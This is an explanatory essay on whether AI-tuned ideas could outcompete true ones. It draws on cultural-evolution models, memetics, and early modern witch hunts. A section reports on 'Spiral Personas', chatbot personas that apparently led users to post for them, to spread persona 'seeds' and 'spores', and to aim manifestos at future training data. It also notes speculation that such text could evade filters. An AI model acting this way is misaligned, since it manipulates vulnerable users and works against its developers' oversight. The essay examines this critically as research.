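# Whether AI-tuned ideas that spread well would outcompete true ones

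## How ideas compete for believers

People get much of what they believe from other people, including parents, teachers, friends, newspapers and, more recently, the human writing that AI chatbots are trained on. Many of these beliefs have rivals. Someone who thinks a vaccine is safe does not usually also think it is dangerous, so each claim can gain believers only among people who do not hold the other. Ideas compete in this sense, although people are the ones who accept, repeat and forget them. An idea can be any belief, story or practice that people learn from others and that has rivals. Researchers often call it a cultural variant.

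Truth helps some ideas win believers, but ideas can also spread or last for other reasons. A rumour can travel because it is alarming, and a mistaken belief can last for decades because nothing in its holders' daily lives contradicts it. Advertisers and propagandists have long used guesswork to take advantage of this. AI makes the process systematic. A program can write many versions of a message, measure which one changes the most minds or gets the most shares, and use the result to write better ones. Tuning means using feedback to adjust a message or a model until it does better on a chosen target. Would ideas that AI has tuned to spread and last displace true ones? And could an idea that makes its holders resistant to persuasion become permanent?

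### Variation, transmission and selection

Cultural evolution is the field that studies how ideas rise and fall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines its subject as socially learned information of every kind, from skills and norms to languages. The field's premise is that such information evolves alongside genes. Darwin argued as early as 1871 that selection favours certain words and grammatical forms. About a century later, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and after them Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, wrote mathematical models of how ideas pass through a population. These early models borrowed from population genetics and epidemiology, as Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) note in *Cultural evolution*, and the field has never settled on a single theory.

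Most researchers of cultural evolution agree that it has three basic properties. Variation means that different versions of an idea exist. For example, one family treats a fever with cold baths and another with blankets. Transmission means that people learn these versions from each other, usually with some loss, since learners mishear and half understand. Selection means that people adopt some versions more often than others. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, give usefulness, popularity and fit with existing practices as typical reasons for adopting a version. They do not include truth among their examples, though a useful practice will often rest on a true belief.

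People get all their genes at conception and keep them for life, whereas they acquire ideas throughout life and can abandon an idea and later take it up again. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) built a mathematical theory on this difference in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*. An idea's long-run success therefore depends both on its transmissibility, or how readily it passes from holders to non-holders, and on its retention, or how long people keep it. These don't always go together. A diet or a catchphrase may reach everyone in one season and vanish in the next, and traits that rise and fade quickly are among the patterns that Strimling and colleagues derived from their equations.

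They also asked whether a single number could predict which idea will prevail, as fitness does for genes. The answer depended on how often people get a chance to learn. With many chances, such a number exists, whether people learn from their parents, other elders or their peers. With few chances, it may be logically impossible to define one. Åblad (2009) adds in a press release on the work, *Cultural evolution continues throughout life says new research theory*, that when exposures are few, the capacity to spread decides the outcome. Someone who reads a phone all day meets rival ideas far more often than a medieval villager did. That probably puts modern audiences nearer the case of many chances, where people have more occasions to abandon an idea that is easy to drop.

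Laboratory experiments also suggest that people strongly tend to keep doing what they already do. In cultural evolution experiments, volunteers make things like paper planes or arrowheads, and at each step they can copy someone, invent something or stay with what they did before. The last is the most common response, according to *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection*. These tasks are very different from religion or politics, but people have more at stake there, so they would probably hold on to their ideas at least as tightly.

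### A model of two rival ideas

A small model makes the trade between spreading and staying exact. Take a population in which each person holds a true idea, a false idea that contradicts it, or neither. Call the share holding a given idea x and the share holding neither u. Then

change in x per year = b·u·x − m·x

The growth rate b is the number of people a holder would win over in a year if nobody else held either idea. The loss rate m is the fraction of holders who drop the idea each year. We multiply b by u because holders meet fewer people who hold neither idea as u falls. A person has to drop one idea before taking up the other.

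Suppose the true idea has b = 0.30 and m = 0.10. Its average holder keeps it for ten years (1/0.10) and, among people who hold neither idea, wins over 0.30 people a year, or three in all. The false idea spreads faster, with b = 0.40, but people also drop it faster, with m = 0.20, so its average holder keeps it for five years and wins over two. These totals equal b/m, which epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number when they calculate it for a disease.

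When almost everyone is uncommitted, the two ideas grow at the same net rate, 20% a year. Their growth rates diverge as uncommitted people become scarce. An idea stops growing once b·u falls to m, or equivalently once u falls to m/b. The false idea reaches that point when half the population is still uncommitted, while the true idea can keep growing until only a third is. As the true idea spreads, u drops below a half, and the false idea then loses more holders each year than it gains. In the end two thirds of the population hold the true idea, one third hold neither, and nobody holds the false one.

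A head start doesn't save the false idea either. Dividing each idea's percentage growth by its own b gives u − 1/3 for the true idea and u − 1/2 for the false one. Although u changes over time, it is the same for both ideas, so the true idea leads by 1/6 every year, whatever the current shares. That lead adds up without limit, and since no share can exceed 100%, the false idea's share has to shrink towards zero.

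Suppose someone now tunes the false idea for retention and halves its loss rate to 0.10. Its holders then keep it for ten years, its ratio rises to 4, and it can grow until only a quarter of the population is uncommitted. The true idea can grow only while more than a third is uncommitted, so it dies out even though nothing about it has changed.

| Idea | b | m | b/m | Share it reaches if unopposed |
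|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 67% |
| False | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 50% |
| False, tuned to last | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 75% |
| False, tuned to spread | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 75% |

Doubling b would have produced the same winner as halving m, but at a different speed. Where the true idea is already established, a small group holding the longer-lasting version of the false idea grows by about 3% a year and doubles in 21 years, while a group holding the faster-spreading version doubles in about ten. Halving m was also more than necessary, since any cut of more than a third would have let the false idea win.

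The numbers are invented, but the result is general. In *Winner Takes All* (2012), Carnegie Mellon computer scientists Prakash, Beutel and colleagues proved that it holds on any connected network if people can hold only one of the two ideas and everyone responds to a given idea in the same way. They define an idea's strength as b/m multiplied by a number that reflects how densely the network connects people. That number is the same for both ideas, so it doesn't affect which is stronger. The stronger idea eliminates the weaker one if its own strength exceeds 1; below that threshold, both die out. In their notation, a convincing rumour that sticks in the mind is simply one with a low loss rate. Their real-world example is search traffic for Facebook and Myspace, in which searches for Myspace, the early leader, fell almost to nothing. The example is suggestive, but it was hand-picked, and searching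 for a website is quite different from believing a claim.

One idea can also take a very long time to eliminate another. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, studied a version in which holders leave only as one generation replaces another. If the weaker idea's adoption rate is 10% below its rival's, it takes ten generations on average to disappear, and this time grows without limit as the two rates converge. Within a lifetime, two ideas with slightly different adoption rates may therefore appear to coexist.

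Bettencourt and colleagues also fitted models of this family to the spread of a real idea, the Feynman diagram, a drawing that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. They counted the authors who used the diagrams in the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. In the simplest model, one adopter among physicists new to the method would have produced between 6 and 50 more. These figures were so large because physicists who learned the diagrams kept using them, and so had a whole career in which to teach others, not because of the adoption rate. A slightly richer model gave an estimated 13 to 40 years of use.

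The American and Japanese data cover only six years, so the estimated lifetime of decades is an extrapolation. A more serious problem is that the model that included sceptics fitted about equally well whether the diagrams or the scepticism had the higher ratio. Bettencourt and colleagues kept only the fits in which the diagrams win, because history had already shown that they did. Since six years of data on one of the most successful ideas in modern physics could not show which side would win, an experiment that follows people for a month after they read a tuned message is much less able to do so.

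### What the model leaves out

The equation has no term for truth, and swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the example would leave the arithmetic unchanged. Truth can affect the outcome only through b or m. A true claim may be easier to defend to a doubtful listener, which raises b, or events may keep confirming it, which lowers m, but a falsehood can have either property as well. Whether tuned falsehoods would outcompete truths therefore depends on whether tuning can add more to the ratio than truth does. It also depends on who does the tuning. If the true idea's advocates halve its loss rate too, its ratio rises to 6 and it comfortably beats the tuned falsehood.

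The simple ranking of rival ideas assumes that both spread through the same network, and it can fail when they don't. Wei, Valler and colleagues, in *Competing memes propagation on networks*, describe a false rumour that spreads on Twitter while the truth spreads between friends on Facebook. Ye (2021), in *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*, proved that on some pairs of networks either rival can win, depending on the starting state, so a head start can decide the winner, though it makes no difference in the simple model.

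Strict exclusion, where holding one idea prevents a person from adopting the other, is also a strong assumption. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reviews research in which both ideas can survive if holding one only lowers a person's chance of adopting the other. This weaker competition is probably more common except between ideas that directly contradict each other, since many people hold beliefs that are hard to reconcile.

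The model also keeps the rates b and m fixed however popular an idea becomes, whereas real people often follow the crowd. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, gives the example of diners choosing among five restaurants. If each new diner copies a random earlier one, the most popular restaurant keeps changing. If diners copy common choices more than proportionately, one restaurant comes to dominate. The model leaves out direct conversion too, in which a believer persuades someone who holds a rival idea, and this matters greatly for ideas that block persuasion.

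The model is still useful. As Jansson describes, a formal model can show that an assumption is sufficient to produce a result without showing that the assumption is the cause in the real world. This model shows that a difference in retention is sufficient for a slower-spreading idea to win outright, but evidence is needed to establish whether retention decides real contests.

### Believing, sharing and keeping

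In the model, a person either holds an idea or does not, and every holder passes it on at the same rate. But real people share stories they do not believe, because the stories are funny or outrageous, and they hold beliefs they never mention. They may also accept a claim and no longer believe it a few days later. Belief, sharing and lasting belief are separate outcomes, and an idea's success at one is weak evidence of its success at another.

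Bettencourt and colleagues describe the growth rate b as the rate at which people come into contact with an idea multiplied by the chance that they adopt it on contact. If people share a message twice as often but each reader is half as likely to believe it, b stays the same. The model represents lasting belief separately, through m.

Research methods differ in whether they capture contact, adoption or loss. A survey taken straight after someone reads a message helps estimate the chance of adoption, and a platform's count of shares helps estimate contact. Measuring loss requires going back to the same people weeks or years later, which is expensive, so researchers have this measurement least often. Convenient measures can mislead badly, as the spread of Feynman diagrams shows. In the early years physicists often cited the founding papers without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s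 many used the diagrams without citing the papers. Citation counts would have overstated adoption early on and understated it later, so Bettencourt and colleagues had to go through the pages by hand.

### Where AI enters

Machines now take part in the variation, transmission and selection of ideas. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate, and their framework shows where tuning could influence which ideas spread.

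AI can produce new variants of ideas, and the best-documented case comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, which had trained largely by playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that no strong human player would have considered. Professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it then improved sharply, partly because players copied the machine's moves and partly because they began finding new ones of their own. So an idea from a machine can spread because it is good. But Go players find out within hours if an idea is bad, and most other beliefs, such as claims about history, health or a distant war, are rarely tested so quickly.

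AI also passes ideas on. A chatbot that answers questions acts as a teacher as well as an archive, and Brinkmann and colleagues expect such systems to preserve knowledge that people would otherwise lose, including languages close to extinction. In the model, this would lower m. *Game-Changing Innovations* treats writing as an earlier invention that lowered the rate at which a population forgets what it knows. Unlike a book, a chatbot can argue back, and Brinkmann and colleagues foresee more open persuasion through conversation, which would affect b. A system that reminds people of a claim and answers their doubts as they arise could lower the loss rate of a false claim as well as a true one.

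Selection is the part of this process where AI has been used longest. Ranking and recommendation algorithms decide which posts, books and people a user comes across. Platforms generally build these algorithms to maximise engagement, because engagement brings in money, and that tends to favour emotional and morally charged material. Selection also shapes chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Raters may prefer pleasing or intuitive answers to accurate ones, and Brinkmann and colleagues list the "spread of highly believable myths" among the possible consequences. They rightly label that list tentative conjecture, since they report no measurement of such myths spreading.

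A single system can compose a message, deliver it in conversation, record the response and revise the message. Human persuaders do this too, but few can repeat the process thousands of times a day. The kind of idea a system produces depends heavily on what it is tuned for. A system tuned for shares is not specifically tuned to produce lasting belief, and may produce the kind of idea that Strimling and colleagues described, which rises and fades quickly. Tuning for retention is harder because the feedback takes months or years to arrive, but the worked example suggests it is more worrying.

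### Four views of what decides the contest

People agree on the arithmetic of b and m but disagree about what determines their values and how much an outsider with a good optimiser could change them.

Memetics, which grew out of Richard Dawkins's comparison of ideas to parasites, treats an idea as a replicator whose success is the number of its copies, regardless of its effect on the people who hold it. In the standard theory of cultural evolution, people copy selectively and generally to their own benefit. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Richerson and Boyd's claim that beliefs leading to early death or social stigma therefore disappear. According to cultural attraction theory, people rebuild ideas from what they heard more than they copy them, so ideas drift towards the forms that human minds find easiest to rebuild. Others think a true claim will persuade, spread or last better than a false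 one when both sides put in equal effort.

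## The view that ideas evolve to serve their own spread

Memetics applies to ideas an argument that the biologist Richard Dawkins first made about genes. Well into the 1960s, most biologists assumed that an adaptation benefits the animal that has it, or else its group or species. This left some behaviour hard to explain, such as that of bees that die stinging an attacker. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins argued that the gene is the real beneficiary, since the bee dies but saves relatives that carry the same genes. Dawkins then extended the argument to culture, which also has variation, transmission and selection. A cultural trait may therefore have its present form "simply because it is advantageous to itself", in a line from Dawkins that Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) quote in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*

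If people pass on some versions of an idea more than others, the features that cause this will build up over many rounds of copying, whether or not they do anyone any good. Memeticists call ideas "selfish" as shorthand for this claim, not because they think ideas want anything.

Susan Blackmore, in *Gene and Meme*, counts usefulness as only one of many survival strategies for ideas. Chvaja (2020), in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, collects several others that memeticists have proposed. An idea can come with an instruction to pass it on, as a chain letter does, a strategy Dawkins emphasized in his 1993 essay "Viruses of the Mind". An idea can also hold people's attention by arousing anger, fear, hunger or lust, or it can spread as part of a larger set of ideas without helping that set succeed. Blackmore thinks that memes at first helped their holders have more children, and that this link ended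 once human brains had become good at imitation.

Memetics did badly as a science. Its supporters never agreed on what a meme is, and some placed memes in the brain while others placed them outside it. Chvaja describes how researchers on gene-culture coevolution left that question alone and instead built and tested models. The *Journal of Memetics* closed after eight years and 41 original studies, for lack of good submissions. Other critics object that people rebuild ideas more than they copy them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of memes after Dawkins, came to accept that there should be no separate science of them. In *Comment on Boudry* (2018), he points out that biologists find the concept of a predator useful without having a field called predatorology.

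### Millikan's challenge

People adopt many ideas for good reasons. If a farmer takes up a new plough because it works better than the old one, it doesn't help to add that the plough design has interests of its own. The philosopher Ruth Millikan turned this observation into a general objection in 2004. Evolution shaped human minds in ways that helped genes to spread, and people also have their own aims. Learning and imitation sometimes misfire, so people pick up ideas that serve neither their genes nor their aims. But Millikan saw no reason to expect these accidents to systematically produce ideas with a third kind of purpose, independent of both.

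Dennett replies with an example from biology. Evolution gives animals rough guides to what is good for their genes. These guides usually work well enough, but because they are rough, other organisms can exploit them. The lancet fluke, a parasitic worm, gets into an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, which harms the ant but helps the fluke. The fluke doesn't understand what it is doing. Flukes that happened to affect ants this way left more descendants, and over many generations small accidents added up to something that looks designed. Dennett argues that ideas can evolve in the same mindless way to exploit human minds.

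This answers Millikan's objection in principle, because repeated selection can turn accidents into a system, but it doesn't show that any actual idea evolved this way. Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) therefore ask in *Parasites of the mind* which ideas would qualify. They first reject two answers that they think make the concept too broad.

Panmemetics is the claim that all of human culture is a swarm of selfish memes. But human purposes explain most of culture, including the plough. Dennett essentially agrees, but thinks the meme's point of view is useful even in these cases. For example, physics explains why physicists write E=mc², but not why the equation appears on T-shirts when Maxwell's equations don't, or why so many people repeat it with only the vaguest notion of what it means.

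The other answer equates parasitic ideas with biologically maladaptive ones, meaning ideas that leave their holders with fewer descendants. This counts too many ideas as parasitic, because people often want things that do nothing for their genes. A couple who forgo children to travel have fewer descendants, but they get what they wanted. It would be odd to call their idea a parasite, since a parasitic idea has to work against the interests of its holders.

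Boudry and Hofhuis conclude that certain systems of false belief evolve to serve their own spread. Their test case is the persecution of witches in early modern Europe. False beliefs are a promising place to look for this because they can turn people's actions against their own aims without changing the aims. Someone who wants to protect a village but is wrong about what threatens it may do the village great harm.

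### How the witch hunts grew

Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for diabolical witchcraft. Belief in harmful magic was much older, but in the fifteenth century several separate fears combined, first in the western Alps, into what historians call the cumulative concept of witchcraft. Witches were thought to make a pact with the Devil, usually through sex, and gain the power to cause disease, kill livestock and destroy harvests. They were also thought to meet at night at gatherings called sabbats, sometimes flying there from far away. Because all of this supposedly happened in secret, jurists classed witchcraft as an exceptional crime to which the normal limits on torture did not apply.

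Hofhuis and Boudry argue that each of these beliefs affected how a trial developed. A hailstorm or a dead cow gave people a reason to look for a witch, and someone in the village usually had a reputation for magic. Torture then produced a confession. If people believed that witches worked alone, the matter could end there. But if they believed in the sabbat, they assumed the convicted witch had seen others there, so interrogators continued the torture until they had names of suspects for further trials. Because people also believed that witches flew at night, those suspects could live in distant towns.

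The hunts around Trier, in western Germany, show the process at its most extreme. They began in the countryside after a long spell of bad weather. A boy then confessed to having attended sabbats and named people from the city. In earlier trials, inquisitors had usually been content with up to 20 names from each suspect, but here one suspect gave 60. Dietrich Flade, a judge and the president of the university, had supervised witch trials before he was accused himself, and the authorities burned him at the stake in 1589. Hofhuis's *Witch-Hunting* (ProSocial World, 2023) reports that hunters killed around 500 people in one small abbey territory nearby, a fifth of its population.

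Trier suffered badly from the hunt, and the city's own records from a few decades later describe it with anguish. But news sheets, sermons and chronicles spread the story across Germany and beyond, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a manual on prosecuting witches that became a standard reference. Readers came to believe that sabbats were huge, that children made good witnesses and that weak evidence was enough. Hunts on a similar scale followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg.

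Beliefs about witches varied widely from place to place. In the province of Holland, people gave little thought to the sabbat, and those who did pictured something like a small dance nearby. Trials there rarely led to more than a few executions and made little news, so the beliefs behind them did not spread far. Beliefs that happened to produce enormous trials became famous because of those trials. A hunt at Wiesensteig in 1562, which killed 62 people after reports of a sabbat attended by dozens, had already influenced other hunts this way. For about seventy years, the belief led to trials and the trials spread the belief. In the terms of the two-idea model, a spectacular trial raised an idea's growth rate b by bringing it to far more people, even if the idea became no more convincing.

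This would explain how a set of beliefs could look designed when nobody designed it. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar who spent much of his career hunting witches, did try to design one, however, and published *The Hammer of Witches* in 1487 to persuade others to follow him. The book mentions the sabbat only in passing, although versions of the notion already existed and it was probably the belief that did most to enlarge a hunt. Historians have found this puzzling. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that Kramer did not know how much the sabbat could enlarge a hunt. They also infer that the book was relatively ineffective, because a long lull in persecutions followed it. That inference is shaky, since Hofhuis later allowed that new notions about witches could exist for years before a hunt broke out. If so, a lull is weak evidence about a book's eventual influence. The book's neglect of the sabbat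 is better evidence that the most effective part of the system was not Kramer's invention.

### Who gained from the hunts

Earlier scholars, also struck by how well the system seemed to work, looked for who benefited from it. Some nineteenth-century historians blamed a campaign by the clergy, and Hugh Trevor-Roper later described witch-hunting as a tool that the Church perfected in the Alps and then used elsewhere. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the rich had invented an enemy to draw the anger of the poor away from themselves. Robert Muchembled argued that city elites were breaking the authority of old women in peasant society. Anne Barstow saw the hunts as a way for men to keep women subordinate. Others suspected the persecutors were after their victims' money. Still others, borrowing from anthropology, thought whole communities benefited because attacking a common enemy released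 tension.

Most specialists now reject all of these as general explanations, and Hofhuis and Boudry rely on the specialists' reasons. In the surviving sources, people warn each other about witches and discuss how to stop them, but nobody discusses how to subdue women or the poor. If the persecutors hid their motives or didn't know them, the pattern of victims should still reveal the plan, and it does not. Misogyny was plainly part of the hunts and most victims were women, but about a quarter were men, women often made the accusations, and elites accused other elites. The persecutors rarely got the victims' property, and trials were expensive. Large hunts left communities more divided than before, which counts against the idea that they released tension.

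Many historians concluded that no general theory would work and that each witch hunt needed its own local explanation. Hofhuis and Boudry think these historians gave up too early, because local explanations don't account for the appearance of design. Cultural group selection, in which customs spread because the groups that have them do better than other groups, also fits poorly. Large hunts damaged the towns that held them, seldom recurred in the same place, and rose and fell too quickly for competition between whole groups to matter. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that random drift, in which ideas become common by luck, may have helped some variants, but they find the combination of pact, sabbat, flight and torture too well suited to its effect to be luck alone.

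On their account, nobody gained much, and the features consistently promoted only more witch-hunting. This is the strongest historical case for memetics, and Hofhuis has since expanded it into a book. Margaret Farrell, who studies the philosophy of biology, was not persuaded. Writing in *Nautilus*, Farrell accepts that witch trials were self-reinforcing, since people under torture named others, but argues that historians could see this without memes and that calling the belief selfish only restates it in Darwinian vocabulary. Farrell offers conformity as an alternative explanation. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, about a third of subjects agreed with a group of actors who gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Perhaps only a few people believed there were witches in their town, and the rest went along.

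Farrell is right about any single hunt. Torture and the demand for names are enough to explain why the panic at Trier grew once it had started. But they don't explain why the beliefs of 1600 contained so many more features that enlarge a hunt than the beliefs of 1450 did. Selection among versions is an answer, and it is a different process from self-reinforcement. Conformity doesn't explain the change, because people can conform to a belief in small sabbats as easily as to a belief in large ones. Farrell concedes that conformity leaves it unclear why these particular beliefs spread.

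### From blind selection to deliberate tuning

If this history is right, blind selection took roughly a century to make the sabbat prominent. It could work only on the trials that happened to take place and whatever news of them got out. Kramer had every reason to find the most effective version, but he had no way to compare versions, and he left out the sabbat, the part that mattered most.

Someone in Kramer's position today could leave the comparison to a tuning program. An idea's most contagious features could show up in a week's data, whereas in the sixteenth century they emerged over generations. The person running the program would not need to understand why those features work. In *Persona Parasitology*, a post that applies the biology of parasites to AI, Douglas argues that a pattern of text could adapt faster than blind selection would allow if it leads a language model to try different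 approaches and keep what works. Biological parasites do not strategise, but language models can do something like reasoning.

Deliberate design also changes the answer to Millikan. When a campaign tunes a slogan to win votes, the slogan serves the campaign, and there is no third kind of purpose to explain. The puzzle returns when a feedback loop produces a result that nobody chose. A ranking system tuned for shares will promote whatever people share, including beliefs that no engineer, advertiser or reader would have deliberately chosen. This is much closer to the witch hunts, except that the rounds of selection are days apart instead of decades.

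Quick feedback on how often ideas are shared does not select for lasting belief, though. Selection among witch beliefs was slower and harsher, because a version became more common only if it survived in manuals and sermons long enough to start a witch hunt somewhere else.

### Chatbot personas that ask to be copied

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes a possible current case of ideas evolving to serve their own spread. Lopez reports reading through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners had begun posting on behalf of a chatbot. These users believed that their chatbot's persona, the character it plays in conversation, had become self-aware. The personas had so much in common, including a fascination with spirals and recursion, that Lopez called them Spiral Personas.

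The posts follow a rough sequence. A user announces that an AI has awakened, then publishes a long manifesto in its name. The user posts less about earlier interests, and soon the chatbot is writing most of the comments. Many of these pairs of users and chatbots then publish "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also make "spores", longer files that describe a particular persona so that a user can recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model. Some write manifestos with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models.

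Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sharp increase at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, then a widely used model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. In the comments, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases and guesses that the true number is in the thousands or tens of thousands. Cases declined in August, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the company brought the model back within days after users protested.

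Those are observations by one person who chose where to look. Other parts of the post are interpretation. Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs, but says little about what those beliefs were, partly to avoid exposing the people concerned. Lopez also lists traits that seemed to make users susceptible, such as heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Without a comparison group of ordinary Reddit users, it is hard to know how much these traits matter. Lopez thinks the pattern most likely emerged without malice on the personas' part, and also believes some users were not harmed.

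It is unclear whether the text spreads by copying. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, GPT-5, and got the expected kind of persona about half the time. This is some evidence of copying, but Lopez also believes that almost any model will produce such a persona fairly easily for someone who is trying to get one. One commenter compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion carries little information, because the other proteins could already take that shape. Similarly, a seed might only trigger behavior the model was already prone to. Another commenter had collected outputs with similar themes, including recursion and the void, from several language models in 2023 and 2024, well before the surge.

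Lopez's own evidence also suggests that the main themes arose independently in most cases, since users were upset to find that others had published "their" insights. Lopez reads this as a clue to what the models want. It is also a problem for the comparison with parasites, because natural selection needs lineages, in which a variant passes its particular features on to its copies. Historians can trace the ideas of the large sabbat and the child witness from Trier, through Binsfeld's manual and the news sheets, to later witch hunts. If most Spiral Personas came straight from GPT-4o's training, they are alike mainly because they share a source, as when people in the same office develop a cough from dust rather than catching a cold from each other.

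The most detailed criticism came from the commenter nostalgebraist, who objected that the post hardly discusses what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is trapped and needs help will naturally post on its behalf, and nostalgebraist saw this as misguided altruism that can be explained without a parasite. By comparison, describing Christianity only in terms of how the Bible gets people to print more Bibles would miss that Christians spread their religion because they think it is true. Lopez answered that the host's motives are irrelevant. An ant infected with the fungus that takes over its behaviour might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Lopez also thought that many users acted from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbots had encouraged.

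Both can be right because they answer different questions. Belief and altruism explain why a given user posts a seed, but not why the seeds in circulation contain appeals to altruism. Selection could explain that if versions with such appeals were copied more than versions without them. It is impossible to tell from Lopez's records whether this happened, because they cover only accounts where the personas had already taken hold.

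### What selection for spread predicts

For most ideas, saying that they spread because people liked them is simpler than saying that they evolved to spread, and both explanations predict the same thing. In *The Case for Memetics*, a defence of the field, Stewart-Williams estimates that the interests of people and their memes coincide perhaps 95% of the time. According to Chvaja, Blackmore asked in 2019 whether any testable prediction separates memetics from ordinary cultural evolution theory, and wrote that she "might as well give up on memetics" if the two were the same.

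At least one prediction separates selection for spread from mere liking. Suppose people find two versions of a belief equally appealing and useful, but one includes a practice that happens to bring it to more people. If only liking matters, neither version should gain on the other, but under selection for spread, the version with the practice should become more common and later versions should pick up more such practices. Torturing suspects for names seems to fit selection for spread, because it is hard to see how it made belief in witches more pleasant to hold. The news from Trier is less clear evidence. Taste alone may explain why the story of the largest hunts travelled furthest, since people like to read about horrors and printers presumably liked to sell them.

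Hofhuis and Boudry also worked backwards, starting with beliefs that had spread and then looking for features that might have helped. The difficulty is that almost any successful idea has some feature that could be said to have helped it. A fair test would record what people in many towns believed before any trials took place, then check whether belief in large sabbats and night flight predicted bigger hunts and more imitators, allowing for differences in harvests and courts. The comparison between Trier and Holland is a start, but it covers only two places, which probably differed in many other ways.

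Douglas tried to avoid this problem by making predictions about Spiral Personas in advance. If selection is strong, distinct strains should appear, some suited to long private relationships and others to public posting. Features that help the text spread, such as asking users to share seeds, should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals and alchemical symbols should drift or disappear. If AI companies filter the material out, versions that evade the filters should appear within months. Douglas named late 2026 as the time to check. Personas that still looked much alike by then would count against strong selection, as would individual personas that kept using several ways of spreading at once. These predictions are better than those memetics has usually produced. But a clever model could also produce new strains and evade filters by reasoning, so Douglas suggests examining whether any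 changes look planned or look like the result of trial and error.

An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers could remove the request to share from a persona's text, then randomly assign willing users to the original or the edited version. If both groups liked their version equally but the original still produced far more copies, the request would be increasing its spread in a way that liking does not explain. AI makes such experiments easy to run, and a tuning system automatically records every version of a message and how far each one spread, which are records that historians of witchcraft lack.

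Even a clear result would not settle how often harmful ideas win. The standard theory of cultural evolution also allows harmful ideas to spread, and Richerson and Boyd use witch trials as an example of a custom that spread despite harming the people who adopted it. They differ from memeticists mainly in how common they expect such cases to be.

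## The view that harm to believers keeps bad ideas in check

Boyd and Richerson expect harmful ideas to be exceptions because people tend to copy those who are doing well. If a belief ruins the people who hold it, others can see this and copy someone else. Boyd and Richerson worked out the mathematics in a 1985 book and made a broader case in 2005. Their account became the standard theory of cultural evolution.

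### Why copying usually pays

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a simple model that copying need not make a population better off, even though it saves people the trouble of finding things out for themselves. Suppose the right crop for this year's conditions is worth 10 to a farmer and the wrong one nothing. Finding the right crop by experiment costs 3, which leaves 7. A farmer who copies a neighbour avoids that cost and gets 10 if the neighbour is right. While copiers are rare, most neighbours have done the experiment, so copiers average more than 7 and copying spreads. As copiers become common, more of them copy other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date. Copying stops spreading when the average copier also gets 7, and by then the population is no better off than if everyone had experimented.

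Boyd and Richerson's way out is that people do not copy blindly. They experiment when the answer is cheap to find, copy when it isn't, and notice how well other people are doing. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, write this preference for success as

chance of adopting another person's practice = 1 / (1 + e^(−δd))

where d is how much better off the other person is and δ is how strongly people respond to the difference. If both people are equally well off, the chance is 50%. If δd is 2, it rises to 88%, and if the other person is worse off by the same amount, it falls to 12%. In the earlier model of two rival ideas, the growth rate b and the loss rate m were fixed numbers. Here they depend on what an idea does for its holders, so visible harm lowers b and raises m.

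Copying successful people does not remove a practice that helps each person who adopts it but hurts the group, so the theory relies on competition between groups to remove it. A group with a damaging custom may lose land and members to its neighbours, or see that they are doing better and adopt their customs.

Zhong and colleagues simulated both processes for two habits of using AI. Some simulated people let AI do most of their work, which quickly raises their average results but makes their work more alike. Others only take suggestions from AI, so they improve less at first, but their work varies more, which leaves more outstanding performers for the next generation to learn from. After 18 generations, a population that began with a few suggestion-takers overtook one that began with a few heavy users. But when everyone could copy anyone, heavy use took over because heavy users were ahead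 at any given moment. Taking suggestions spread only if people kept mostly to their own group. In one run, it spread when 85% of contacts were within the group, but across 100 runs it spread only above about 90%.

These results show what follows from certain assumptions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model theirs builds on lacks strong empirical validation. Even so, the need for boundaries between groups is a problem for anyone who relies on group competition today. If a message reaches every country in the same week, there is no group without it left for comparison.

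### Useful ideas and true ones

Harm to believers favours true ideas only when believing them leads to better results. Suppose one village avoids a swamp for fear of spirits and another because its mosquitoes carry malaria. Both villages stay healthy, and a neighbour who copies the healthy could pick up either explanation. The true belief gains an advantage only when circumstances change. If mosquitoes start breeding in water barrels at home, only the people who know that mosquitoes carry malaria can work out what to do.

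Many false beliefs do little harm to the people who hold them. Someone who is wrong about the effects of a tariff is barely harmed by the mistake, because one person's opinion rarely changes the outcome. But agreeing with friends and colleagues brings benefits every day. In such cases, copying successful people can spread a falsehood that is popular among the people whose approval helped them succeed.

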